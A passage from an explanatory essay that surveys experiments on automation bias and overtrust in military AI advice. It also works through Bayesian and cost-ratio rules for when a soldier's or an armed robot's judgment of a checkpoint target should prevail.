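The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The researchers scored each person's background in AI based on quiz answers, exposure to the subject and practical experience.

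People with a moderate background relied on the AI most. They had a 25% chance of switching after its advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve measures willingness to rely on the AI rather than automation bias, because switching was right whenever the advice corrected a mistake. The downward part of the curve is also based on relatively few people. Three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. An army could not safely conclude from the curve that one more course on AI would move soldiers past the peak.

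Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The best performers also distinguished between sources, switching in about 20% of rounds for a tested AI and 16% for an untested one, while the worst performers switched at similar rates for both. The West Point results fit this pattern, since the cadets, who were good at the task, responded to the description, while the civilians, who were mostly guessing, did not. People may need enough skill to form a useful judgment of their own before they can use information about a machine's reliability.

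### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to a robot's disagreement when they can no longer check the evidence. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

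The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could mean the deaths of children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. The robot disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds, chosen at random. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
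| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who listened to the robot did worse than chance because it disagreed with them at random. If a person is right 65% of the time, a machine that contradicts them at random will be wrong in 65% of those disagreements.

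People changed their answers mainly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 on average, and those who reversed it at 49. The second group's confidence was still only 48 after reversing, so they decided whether to launch a missile based on an identification they were unsure of. Participants were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, so the robot had more influence when it argued against killing.

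The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than its image on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when a plain machine displayed its assessment in a text box, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid. An armed robot that communicates through text on a screen could therefore be about as persuasive as one with a face.

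Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. Deferring to a machine can be sensible, and it would have helped here if the robot had been better at the task than the participants. They believed it was, and in the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They formed this belief without seeing a single confirmed success. People who doubt their own memory may well blame it, rather than the robot, when the robot often contradicts them.

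None of these experiments took place in combat. The participants were mostly students and members of the public, they had no deadline for their answers, and Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. Stress might make people defer more to the machine, or cling to their first impression as the crew of the Vincennes did.

### What a person can see, and what a person should do

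The reversal rates of 58% and 67% are shares of disagreements, so they should be compared with the rough estimates from the aircraft task of 10% for cadets and a third for civilians. One of several possible causes of the remaining gap is that participants in the aircraft task had just compared a visible wing or tail with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown image.

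An Australian experiment supports the idea that people are hard to sway when they can see clearly. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in a situation close to the one at the checkpoint. Each cadet played a gunner who protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission by controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached with a rifle or a camera, or with a gun or a phone. The cadet could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

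The labels had no detectable effect, good or bad, on whether the cadets shot. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes, but warn against assuming that such software would have no effect in real combat. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The labels also only named objects and did not recommend firing, so a cadet could disagree with a label without rejecting an instruction. A score of 0.95 for "hostile" beside a blurred thermal image would be harder to ignore.

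Advice had more effect when people were deciding what to do than when they were identifying what was there. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months on simulated command tasks. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, and sacrificing all the civilians resulted in the fewest deaths overall.

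After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen returned to their original choice. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed just from being asked again. But if a robot can change the same person's choice in both directions within a few minutes, people may give the latest message on the screen too much weight.

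*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment closer to a firing decision. Cadets played drone operators, working with an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI, and had to weigh an attack against the risk to bystanders. Both AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when an AI was involved, though that feeling would not reduce a soldier's responsibility under military law.

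### When the robot drives away

An operator can ignore a machine's advice, but in a conflict of control the machine is already doing something else. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of Tessier and Dehais's first experiment, in which a battery failure sent a ground robot in Toulouse back to base while its operator was examining a target. The researchers recorded where the operators looked and their heart rates.

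The 13 operators were French defence staff who had handled robots before. Each sat in a closed room and drove a real robot outdoors through its camera. The operator had to bring the robot within 1.5 metres of the target to read the short message on each side. Once the robot had started to return home, the operator could take back control by moving the joystick, but only while holding it.

The nine operators who missed the warnings kept taking the robot back to the target, but it rolled away each time they released the stick. They had about 50 seconds to work out what was happening. The other four quickly saw the battery warning and let the robot go.

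| During the battery failure | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Areas of the screen looked at, out of nine | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Operators who looked at the battery indicator | None | All four |
| Rise in heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 17 | 3 |

Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one source of information that they fail to notice others. Dehais and colleagues argue that the conflict itself is a stressor that narrows attention further. The nine operators looked at fewer parts of the screen during the failure than just before it, even though the video was no harder to watch. A warning light is therefore less useful during a failure, because the operator is less likely to look at it.

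The experiment involved only 13 people and one kind of failure, and the researchers did not compare the nine and the four statistically because the second group was too small. The four had also scanned more of the screen and had lower heart rates before anything went wrong, so some of the apparent effect of the conflict may be a difference between people. That difference could be useful to an army, because it suggests that operators' eye movements during routine work may help predict who will miss a warning.

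The operators had trained on the robot for 20 minutes and had practised a battery failure once. The experimenters had told them to let the robot return immediately if one happened, and had checked that they understood. When the battery failed a few minutes later, most of them still did not recognise it.

### Taking the picture away

If operators do not see warnings, another warning is unlikely to help. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried removing the video that operators were staring at. When the robot's battery failed, the video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then replaced it for three seconds and stayed for three more over the restored video. The robot stood still in the meantime.

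Eight of 12 operators persisted without this interruption. In a second group that had it, all 11 operators understood what had happened, and 10 let the robot go. (The 12 operators appear to be largely the same people as the 13 above, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence.) Nine of the 11 looked away from the video area during the second it was blank, and five of those nine looked straight at the battery gauge. During the failure, the second group spent 60% of its viewing time on the video, compared with 91% for the group without the interruption, and its average heart rate was less than two beats per minute above resting level.

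The remaining operator understood the message but drove on. Tessier and Dehais report two such operators in what seems to be an account of the same trial. In an earlier flight-simulator study by Dehais and others, 2 of 13 pilots who received a similar interruption continued a dangerous landing even though they knew the risk. An interruption can alert operators to a problem they missed, but it cannot settle a disagreement over whether the target is worth losing the robot.

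The trial does not show which part of the treatment worked, because the 11 operators got a blank screen, a plain explanation in the middle of their view and a robot that stopped moving, while the others got none of these. An explanation laid over the video, without the blank second, might have worked as well. That matters a great deal for an armed robot, because the car at the checkpoint would cover 60 metres during the four seconds without video.

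Dehais and colleagues recommend such interruptions only in highly dangerous situations where ordinary alerts have failed. They suggest using an eye tracker to detect tunnelling and decide when and where to remove information. Heart rate is a less suitable trigger because it varies between people, changes with emotion and is hard to interpret over a few seconds.

### Which remedies have soldiers tried?

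The blank screen is one of several ways to help people judge better when a machine contradicts them. The best-documented tests have used cadets and defence staff rather than combat troops.

| Remedy | Who tried it | Did researchers compare it with doing without? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | West Point cadets, students, the public | No, everyone judged first |
| Stating how well tested the machine is | West Point cadets, the public | Yes, against a description as still being tested |
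| Explaining what the machine is doing and why | Various groups, often on military tasks | Yes, in 17 experiments |
| Interrupting the display | French defence staff | Yes, with 23 people |
| Training | West Point cadets | Only against civilians |

**Judging first** is not enough by itself, although it gives people their own view of the car to compare with the robot's label. Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer first, and most of them still gave it up. To find out how much judging first helps, researchers would need another group that saw the machine's answer from the start.

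Holbrook and colleagues point to a related study by Buçinca and others, in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust in an AI that helped to plan healthy meals. Such measures include a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Delays matter less in meal planning than in combat. At the checkpoint, the soldier needs five seconds to form a view and the robot needs three to classify the car, so if both start at once, hiding the robot's label until the soldier has answered would add little delay. Hiding the label would be a bad idea when a drone is eight seconds away.

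Judging first also works only as well as people can judge. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, found that tiredness made them more confident in their false alarms. In Holbrook's experiments, confidence kept people from giving in, so tired soldiers may hold out against the robot when they are wrong.

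**Stated reliability** affects what people do, as the West Point cadets' response to a "tested" source shows. Whether it helps depends on whether the statement is true of the case in front of them. In a submarine periscope experiment with 98 Australian students, a simulated adviser that identified ships was designed to be always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was right 50% of the time overall, but an operator who knew only that figure would have trusted it too little in clear weather and far too much in fog. According to the study's title, *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, people matched their trust to the machine better when it communicated something useful, and a humanlike manner did not help.

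For the checkpoint robot, a useful statement would therefore specify conditions, such as "often wrong about vans at dusk", and someone would need to have tested the robot under those conditions.

The largest body of evidence is on **explanations**. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on showing operators what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. About half used military tasks, mostly supervising drones or supporting ground troops, though the participants were not necessarily soldiers. In one experiment, a display showed a robotic squad member's current resources, its priorities as it followed the squad, the effect on its future resources, and how uncertain all this was.

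Such information generally improved people's grasp of the situation and their performance without adding to their workload. The benefit was clearest when people were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising its work. But results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display, and earlier reviews had found that more information did not reliably improve performance. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The more effective designs got people to check the machine's output themselves.

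In an engagement, the position of an explanation may matter as much as its content. The Toulouse robot's screen showed the low battery, the change of mode and the new destination, which together fully explained its behaviour, but the operators were looking elsewhere. If a short reason such as "did not slow at the sign" appears next to the picture of the car, the soldier can check it in a second, but may not read a panel of probabilities in the corner.

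Training is the factor armies can most easily change, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than the West Point results might suggest. The cadets had more military training and more education about AI than the civilians, but they also differed in skill, nationality and choice of career, so training may not explain the results. In Toulouse, brief training on the same failure did not help most of the operators. They had practised recognising the battery warning in an exercise, but then met it in the middle of a task they badly wanted to finish.

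What trainees experience may matter more than what instructors tell them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Van de Merwe and colleagues likewise write that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a critical problem and intervene in time. Soldiers who train with a robot that classifies every car correctly could therefore be poorly prepared when it later misclassifies one.

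Instructors could plant errors in the robot's output, including when the soldier is busy with something else. They would have to choose carefully how many to plant. If the robot is wrong in a third of the exercises but only one case in a thousand on the road, soldiers may learn to dismiss its warnings, including some about real bombs.

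## Whose judgment of a target should prevail?

If an army has tested a soldier and a machine on the same kinds of target, following whichever was right more often can do more harm at a checkpoint than never firing.

Suppose the robot flags 90% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones. The soldier, judging alone, recognises 80% of hostile vehicles and mistakes 15% of civilian ones for attackers, so the robot is better on both counts. Suppose also that one vehicle in five is hostile, as on a very dangerous road, and that a wrong shot does 10 units of harm and a missed attacker does 2. The table shows the results of different rules for 1,000 vehicles, 200 of them hostile. The last two rows assume that the soldier and the robot err independently.

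| Rule | Civilian vehicles fired on | Attackers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Follow the machine | 80 | 20 | 840 |
| Follow the soldier | 120 | 40 | 1,280 |
| Fire only if both judge the vehicle hostile | 12 | 56 | 232 |
| Fire if either does | 188 | 4 | 1,888 |

Following the more accurate party is more than twice as bad as never firing. Accuracy weights all errors equally, but here one kind is five times as bad as the other. Following only one party also ignores the other's evidence.

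### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule keeps both opinions. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a target is hostile divided by the probability that it is not. Each verdict has a likelihood ratio, which is how often that verdict occurs with hostile targets divided by how often it occurs with others. If the errors are independent once the target's true nature is fixed, the probabilities multiply, and

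odds after both verdicts = prior odds × machine's ratio × soldier's ratio.

The machine's alarm has a ratio of 0.90/0.10 = 9, and its silence a ratio of 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. For the soldier, "hostile" has a ratio of 0.80/0.15 = 5.3 and "civilian" a ratio of 0.20/0.85 = 0.24. The prior odds at the checkpoint are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the machine raises an alarm and the soldier thinks the car is civilian, the odds that it is hostile are 0.25 × 9 × 0.24, or about 0.53, which is a probability of 0.35.

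Whether 0.35 is enough to fire depends on how much harm each outcome would do. The firing threshold is still the harm from a wrong shot divided by the combined harm from a wrong shot and a missed threat, as it was for the robot's score alone. At the checkpoint this is 10/12, or 0.83. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) uses a fuller version that also counts the harm from correct decisions. If shooting a real car bomb does 1 unit of harm because the blast injures bystanders, a correct shot prevents only 1 unit of harm instead of 2, and the threshold rises to 10/11, or 0.91.

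Suppose the same two judges must identify incoming missiles, and 60% of the tracks on the screen are real. If a wasted interceptor counts as a loss of 1 and a missed missile as a loss of 10, the threshold probability for firing is 1/11, or about 0.09.

| Machine | Soldier | Probability hostile, checkpoint | Probability hostile, missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Hostile | Not hostile | 0.35 | 0.76 |
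| Not hostile | Hostile | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Not hostile | Not hostile | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Threshold for firing** | | **0.83** | **0.09** |

At the checkpoint, a shot is justified only if the soldier and the machine both judge the target hostile, whereas against missiles an alarm from either is enough. Engineers who combine sensors call these the AND rule and the OR rule, two of the simple voting rules that *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes. Both rules give the soldier and the machine equal standing. When they disagree, the one who prevails is the one favoring the action that would do less harm if it were mistaken, which is holding fire at the checkpoint and firing at a possible missile.

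The prior probability that a vehicle is hostile matters as much as the harm from each kind of error. At the checkpoint, the machine's alarm would justify firing over the soldier's objection only if more than about 70% of vehicles were hostile. If fewer than about 9% were, firing would not be justified even when both judged a vehicle hostile. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is hostile, a vehicle that both judge hostile has only a 0.33 probability of being hostile. The rule "fire if both agree" would therefore be far too permissive for most real checkpoints.

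The missile rule is just as fragile. With Patriot's nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties in Iraq, and assuming one track per sortie, a track that both hypothetical judges called a missile would have been one only about 1% of the time, well below the 9% threshold. That threshold is also based on a wrong shot only wasting an interceptor. It would be much higher if the shot might kill a pilot.

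Two good opinions can still be much stronger evidence than one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases, with false alarms in 1% of healthy people. One positive result raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent ones raise it to 83.1%.

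*Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014) proves that when a rule requires both parties to agree, or accepts an alarm from either one, seeing the other party's verdict adds nothing if each already uses the best threshold for the team. The team would therefore decide just as well if an ideal soldier judged the target without first seeing the robot's label. Real soldiers often defer to machines, so keeping the two opinions separate may help.

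### Two opinions from one camera

The multiplication fails if the soldier and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. Chair and Varshney's standard rule for combining detectors requires independent observations for the same reason. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) applies this rule to recognising a phone's owner.

If the soldier judges the car only from the robot's thermal image, a hot engine under a thin bonnet might mislead both. When their errors are independent, the soldier makes the same mistake in 15% of the robot's false alarms. If that figure rises above 36%, with everything else unchanged, their agreement no longer raises the probability that the alarm is correct to the threshold of 0.83. If the soldier just repeats the robot's label, the probability is 0.69, the same as after the robot's alarm alone.

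Shared errors also make it less reassuring when the soldier and the machine agree that a track is not hostile. In the missile case, if their errors overlap as much as their error rates allow, the probability of a missile after two "not hostile" verdicts rises from 0.04 to 0.15. That is above the threshold for firing, so applying the threshold would mean firing at a track that both had judged harmless. An army that found this absurd would have to reconsider its prior or the harm it assigns to each kind of error, or buy a different sensor.

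Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has. In their model, people double-count this shared evidence because they treat the machine's advice as independent. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes its user less accurate, so it is better to withhold the advice until the machine improves. With high overlap, the assisted human is never the best choice, so the human should decide alone until the machine is good enough to decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model with one bias, so they don't show which case a real checkpoint fits. But they suggest that a radar might help the soldier more than a better classifier for the same video, even if the classifier scored higher when tested on its own.

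People and machines seem to make usefully different errors. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) calculated the accuracy of an ideal referee that picked the right answer whenever either party gave it. With this referee, adding a human who was right 82% of the time raised one classifier's accuracy from 85% to almost 96%, and human-machine pairs had a higher maximum accuracy than pairs of machines. No real referee would do this well, since it would have to know who was right. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), people's decisions tend to correlate more with other people's than with a machine's. A second soldier behind the same barrier may therefore add less to the first soldier's judgment than the robot does.

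### A score that means less than it appears to

A numerical score carries more information than a plain alarm, but only if it is accurate. Suppose the robot gives a car a 0.97 probability of being hostile, already allowing for how many vehicles on the road are hostile. That is odds of about 32 to 1. The soldier's judgment of "civilian" multiplies those odds by 0.24, which leaves a 0.88 probability that the car is hostile, so the robot's judgment would prevail. If only 80% of cars with that score are really hostile, the probability after the soldier's objection is about 0.48, and the robot should hold fire.

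Armies can correct for this if they have the right records. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) adjusts a classifier's scores to match how often it is right and combines them with a table of the mistakes people typically make. On image-recognition tasks, the combination made fewer errors on average than the human or the classifier alone.

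A score can be accurate on average and still mislead when the soldier disagrees with it. Suppose a system gives each of 100 cars a 0.95 probability of being hostile, and 95 of them are. The soldier correctly identifies all five civilian cars but mistakes two hostile ones for civilian. Only two of the seven disputed cars are hostile, or 29%, far below the 95% that the score implies.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general version of this. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations be less accurate than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Following the more confident party and averaging the probabilities both fail in this way. The exception is a calibrated party that is completely certain, because nothing the other party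 knows could change the answer. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors.

That rule is sensible for an army that knows nothing about how the two parties' errors are related, but too cautious for one that does. The theorem concerns a worst case and counts all errors equally, and Peng and colleagues point out that independent errors, or data on how the parties perform together, can make better rules possible. To justify the rule that both must agree, an army would have to test the soldier and the robot on the same vehicles and record their joint errors, because separate accuracy figures don't show how those errors are related.

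### When the enemy knows the rule

Requiring agreement lets an attacker get through by fooling either judge. Suppose attackers learn to disguise their cars so that the robot never flags one. The robot would still fire on 12 civilian vehicles per 1,000, but on no attackers. The total loss would be 520, which is worse than never firing. Handing the decision to the soldier would not solve the problem, since the soldier's alarm alone gives a probability of only about 0.6. The post would need another source of information or a stronger barrier.

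The agreement rule protects better against an enemy who wants the robot to shoot civilians. Even if someone could make every civilian car trigger the machine's alarm, the soldier would still block 85% of the wrong shots. Under the either-alarm rule, a missile that evades the machine still has to get past the soldier, but decoys that fool the machine can use up all the interceptors.

Soldiers can be deceived too. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) mentions fighters who hide their weapons, travel with a child or feed false data into intelligence networks. It also describes the opposite error, in which a soldier rejects good evidence that someone is a civilian because the report might be a trick. Fear of deception is a reason to give a source less weight, but not to treat "civilian" as if it meant "hostile". At this checkpoint, giving an alarm less weight means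 holding fire.

### What only the soldier knows

The soldier's 80% and 15% are for an average glance at an average car, so they don't apply if the soldier recognises the driver as the village baker. Suppose soldiers recognise such a driver 100 times as often in civilian cars as in hostile ones. The ratio is not infinite because an attacker might have forced the baker to drive. Recognising the baker then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01, instead of the 0.24 for the soldier's ordinary objection. Even with the accurate 0.97 score, which outweighed that ordinary objection, the probability that the car is hostile would be only 0.24, and the soldier's judgment should prevail.

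Soldiers can sometimes see evidence that a robot's sensors miss. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, note that a coloured marking such as a red cross may not stand out to an infrared sensor. A robot with only a thermal camera could treat an ambulance as an ordinary van, however well its designers had trained it. If the soldier's button sends only "civilian", the robot can't distinguish a report of a red cross from a vague feeling. The interface therefore needs a separate way to report a specific reason, or a rule that a stated reason stops the gun.

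Sometimes choosing between the two parties cannot work. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, describe a task in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four classes is correct. The machine has one fact and the human has the other, so each can only guess between two classes and is right half the time. No method of picking one party's answer does better than half, but a system with both facts is always right. They propose that the machine ask the person for the missing fact rather than for a verdict. At the checkpoint, the robot could display "Red cross on the door?", though getting an answer would take time.

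### Teaching the machine when to hand over

A soldier supervising six robots cannot look at every car they flag, as they could with only one robot. The oldest solution is for the machine to abstain when it is unsure. *Humble Machines* (2022) depicts this as a grey band around the decision threshold, where cases can go back to a human. But a case that is hard for the machine, such as a car in fog, may be just as hard for the soldier.

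Learning to defer takes the human's likely performance into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a machine that learns both to classify cases and to decide which to hand over to a person. When all errors cost the same, the ideal system defers if the person's chance of being right about the case is at least as high as the probability of the machine's most likely class. If the robot gives a 0.70 probability that a van is hostile and soldiers are right about 80% of such vans, it hands the decision to them. If they are right about only 60% at dusk, it doesn't defer.

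To learn this, the system needs past cases with both the true answer and the human's answer. One common method adds "defer" to the list of classes and rewards that choice during training whenever the human was right. Training the system to classify and defer at the same time can focus the machine on cases that people often get wrong. In one task in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), over 68% of the human errors fell in a region with 10% of the cases. Joint training cut the machine's error rate there from 29% to zero, but made the machine worse in another region, where the humans were almost perfect.

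Kaza and colleagues, funded by Canada's defence department, tested a related method on a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects to see details such as speed, altitude and weapons, then followed a decision tree to label each one hostile or non-hostile. When followed correctly, the tree detected 87% of hostile objects with 4.6% false alarms. The machine used a simpler tree, which detected 81% with 18% false alarms. The penalty was 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile object.

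The method compares the expected loss from the machine's best decision with the expected loss from referring the object to a person. If the machine estimates a 0.40 chance that the object is hostile, the expected loss is 4.8 for its own decision and about 0.8 for a person who follows the tree perfectly, so it should refer the object. At 0.95, the expected loss is 0.4 for the machine and about 1.5 for the person, so the machine should make the decision itself. The calculation also allows for workload, because people took 9 to 15 seconds per object and made more errors when they had too many objects to judge.

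In the main experiment, 14 participants handled objects chosen either by this method or at random, and the method produced clearly lower costs. But random selection is a weak baseline, and the estimates of human performance came from a first experiment that excluded 10 of 28 people for completing less than 55% of the tasks. An army can't exclude slow soldiers from its results in the same way, and a method that overestimates their performance will send them too much work.

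Human performance also changes during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A similar rise in the soldier's false alarms, from 15% to 26%, would lower the probability after two alarms at the checkpoint from 0.92 to 0.87. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adjusts for this using the person's workload. Mou and colleagues instead give the system the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, which improved results with simulated experts. At a checkpoint, that record would have large gaps because nobody may find out whether a car that turned away was hostile.

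Deferring cases to people can make them less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that standard deferral methods can give people a lopsided mix of cases. In their experiment with 226 people, those who received a very unbalanced set were less accurate on the more common class than those who received a more balanced one. If most of the cases a robot refers to a soldier are car bombs, the soldier may start to misjudge them.

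A more basic problem for an armed robot is that a system that defers also decides when the soldier has no say. If it is confident but wrong, it will decide the case itself. Its training data usually lack the information the soldier would have used, as the formal set-up in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) makes explicit. Learning to defer therefore seems better suited to choosing which cars a busy soldier should look at first than to choosing which cars the robot may fire on without the soldier.

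### How much does the soldier contribute?

A rule can give a soldier the final decision and still leave the soldier with little influence over what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence and apply it to an autonomous weapon. Their measure uses entropy, *H*, which expresses how unpredictable something is. If *Z* is whether the weapon fires and *Y* is the machine's classification, the human's share is

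*H*(*Z* given *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The soldier's share is 0 if the machine's classification completely determines whether the weapon fires, and 1 if it gives no information about whether the weapon fires. At the checkpoint, under the agreement rule, the weapon never fires when the machine raises no alarm, and fires 60% of the time when it does. The soldier's share in this case is about 0.4.

In Douer and Meyer's model, the human's share depends heavily on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, a rational human contributes less than 20%, even with the power to overrule every classification. Because the model ignores time, the share is the same whether the human must approve each shot or can only stop it. The share rises if the human weighs errors very differently from the machine's designers, since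 the human then has reason to rely less on the machine.

The model assumes ideal users. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with real users. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, as if inspecting factory goods. A classifier helped them by showing a red or green signal. The researchers made the task easy or hard for the students, and the classifier strong or weak.

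| Person | Classifier | Ideal human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap came when weak judges worked with a strong classifier. The judges contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and the pair's combined sensitivity was 2.0, against 2.3 for the classifier alone, so the judges would have done better to copy its signal. When both were strong, the pair reached 2.6, which was higher than either could reach alone.

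A high human share is therefore a poor goal in itself, because an army could raise it by using a worse classifier or encouraging soldiers to interfere. A low share can also mislead, because entropy measures how often the human changes the outcome, not how much each change matters. A soldier who stops one shot in 1,000 has a tiny share, even if that shot would have hit a school bus. The measure is more useful as a warning. If the share is close to zero, the person who approves the shots is probably not much of a safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame them as if they were.

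### Can one scale hold both kinds of death?

All these rules depend on the ratio between two harms, and many people will object to that ratio. They will say that the death of a family at a checkpoint and the death of the soldiers behind it are different wrongs, because the army kills the family but fails to protect the soldiers. On this view, assigning 10 to one and 2 to the other makes a moral judgment look more precise than it is, and implies that saving enough soldiers could justify killing any number of civilians. The harms also vary, since a car may hold one person and a bus 40.

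Any fixed threshold for firing implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong shot and the harm of a missed attacker, even if the manual doesn't state one. A robot that fires when the estimated probability that its target is an attacker reaches 0.95 behaves as though a wrong shot were 19 times as bad as a missed attacker, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same point about medical software, where an engineer or policy maker who moves the threshold changes how many patients suffer each kind of error.

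No one has to settle on one exact cost ratio, either. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, sets out seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, for evaluating its decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) instead identifies the ratios at which judges' decisions about defendants are better than a risk score's. For the risk of missing a court date, the judges' decisions were better if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative.

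The same approach works at the checkpoint, where firing only when the robot and its operator agree is the best rule if a wrong shot is between about 0.5 and 12 times as bad as a missed attacker. Two officers who put the ratio at 2 and at 10 can therefore sign the same order. Above 12, the robot should never fire, even when both agree.

The reply works against anyone who accepts a fixed threshold but refuses to compare the harms of the two errors. It doesn't show that weighing those harms is the right way to decide whom to kill. Someone may set a high threshold because the law presumes that people are civilians, in which case the ratio of 19 is a result of the threshold and not the reason for it. Others may reject fixed thresholds and want a person to judge each case. That person will also risk more of one error to avoid the other, probably less consistently, but can take account of the bus.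 Anyone who holds that no number of missed attackers could outweigh one civilian death has to keep the robot's gun locked, because even two alarms at this checkpoint are wrong about one time in 13.

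## How can a disagreement be settled in seconds?

A car doing 54 km/h covers the last 300 metres to the checkpoint in 20 seconds. The soldier and the robot have only part of that time to settle a disagreement, because the robot needs some of it to classify the car and the gun or barrier needs some of it to act. The table divides up the 20 seconds, using assumed but plausible times.

| Step | Seconds | Car's distance afterwards |
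|---|---|---|
| Robot classifies the car | 3 | 255 m |
| Soldier notices the alert | 1 | 240 m |
| Soldier looks at the car and the screen | 5 | 165 m |
| Soldier presses a button | 1 | 150 m |
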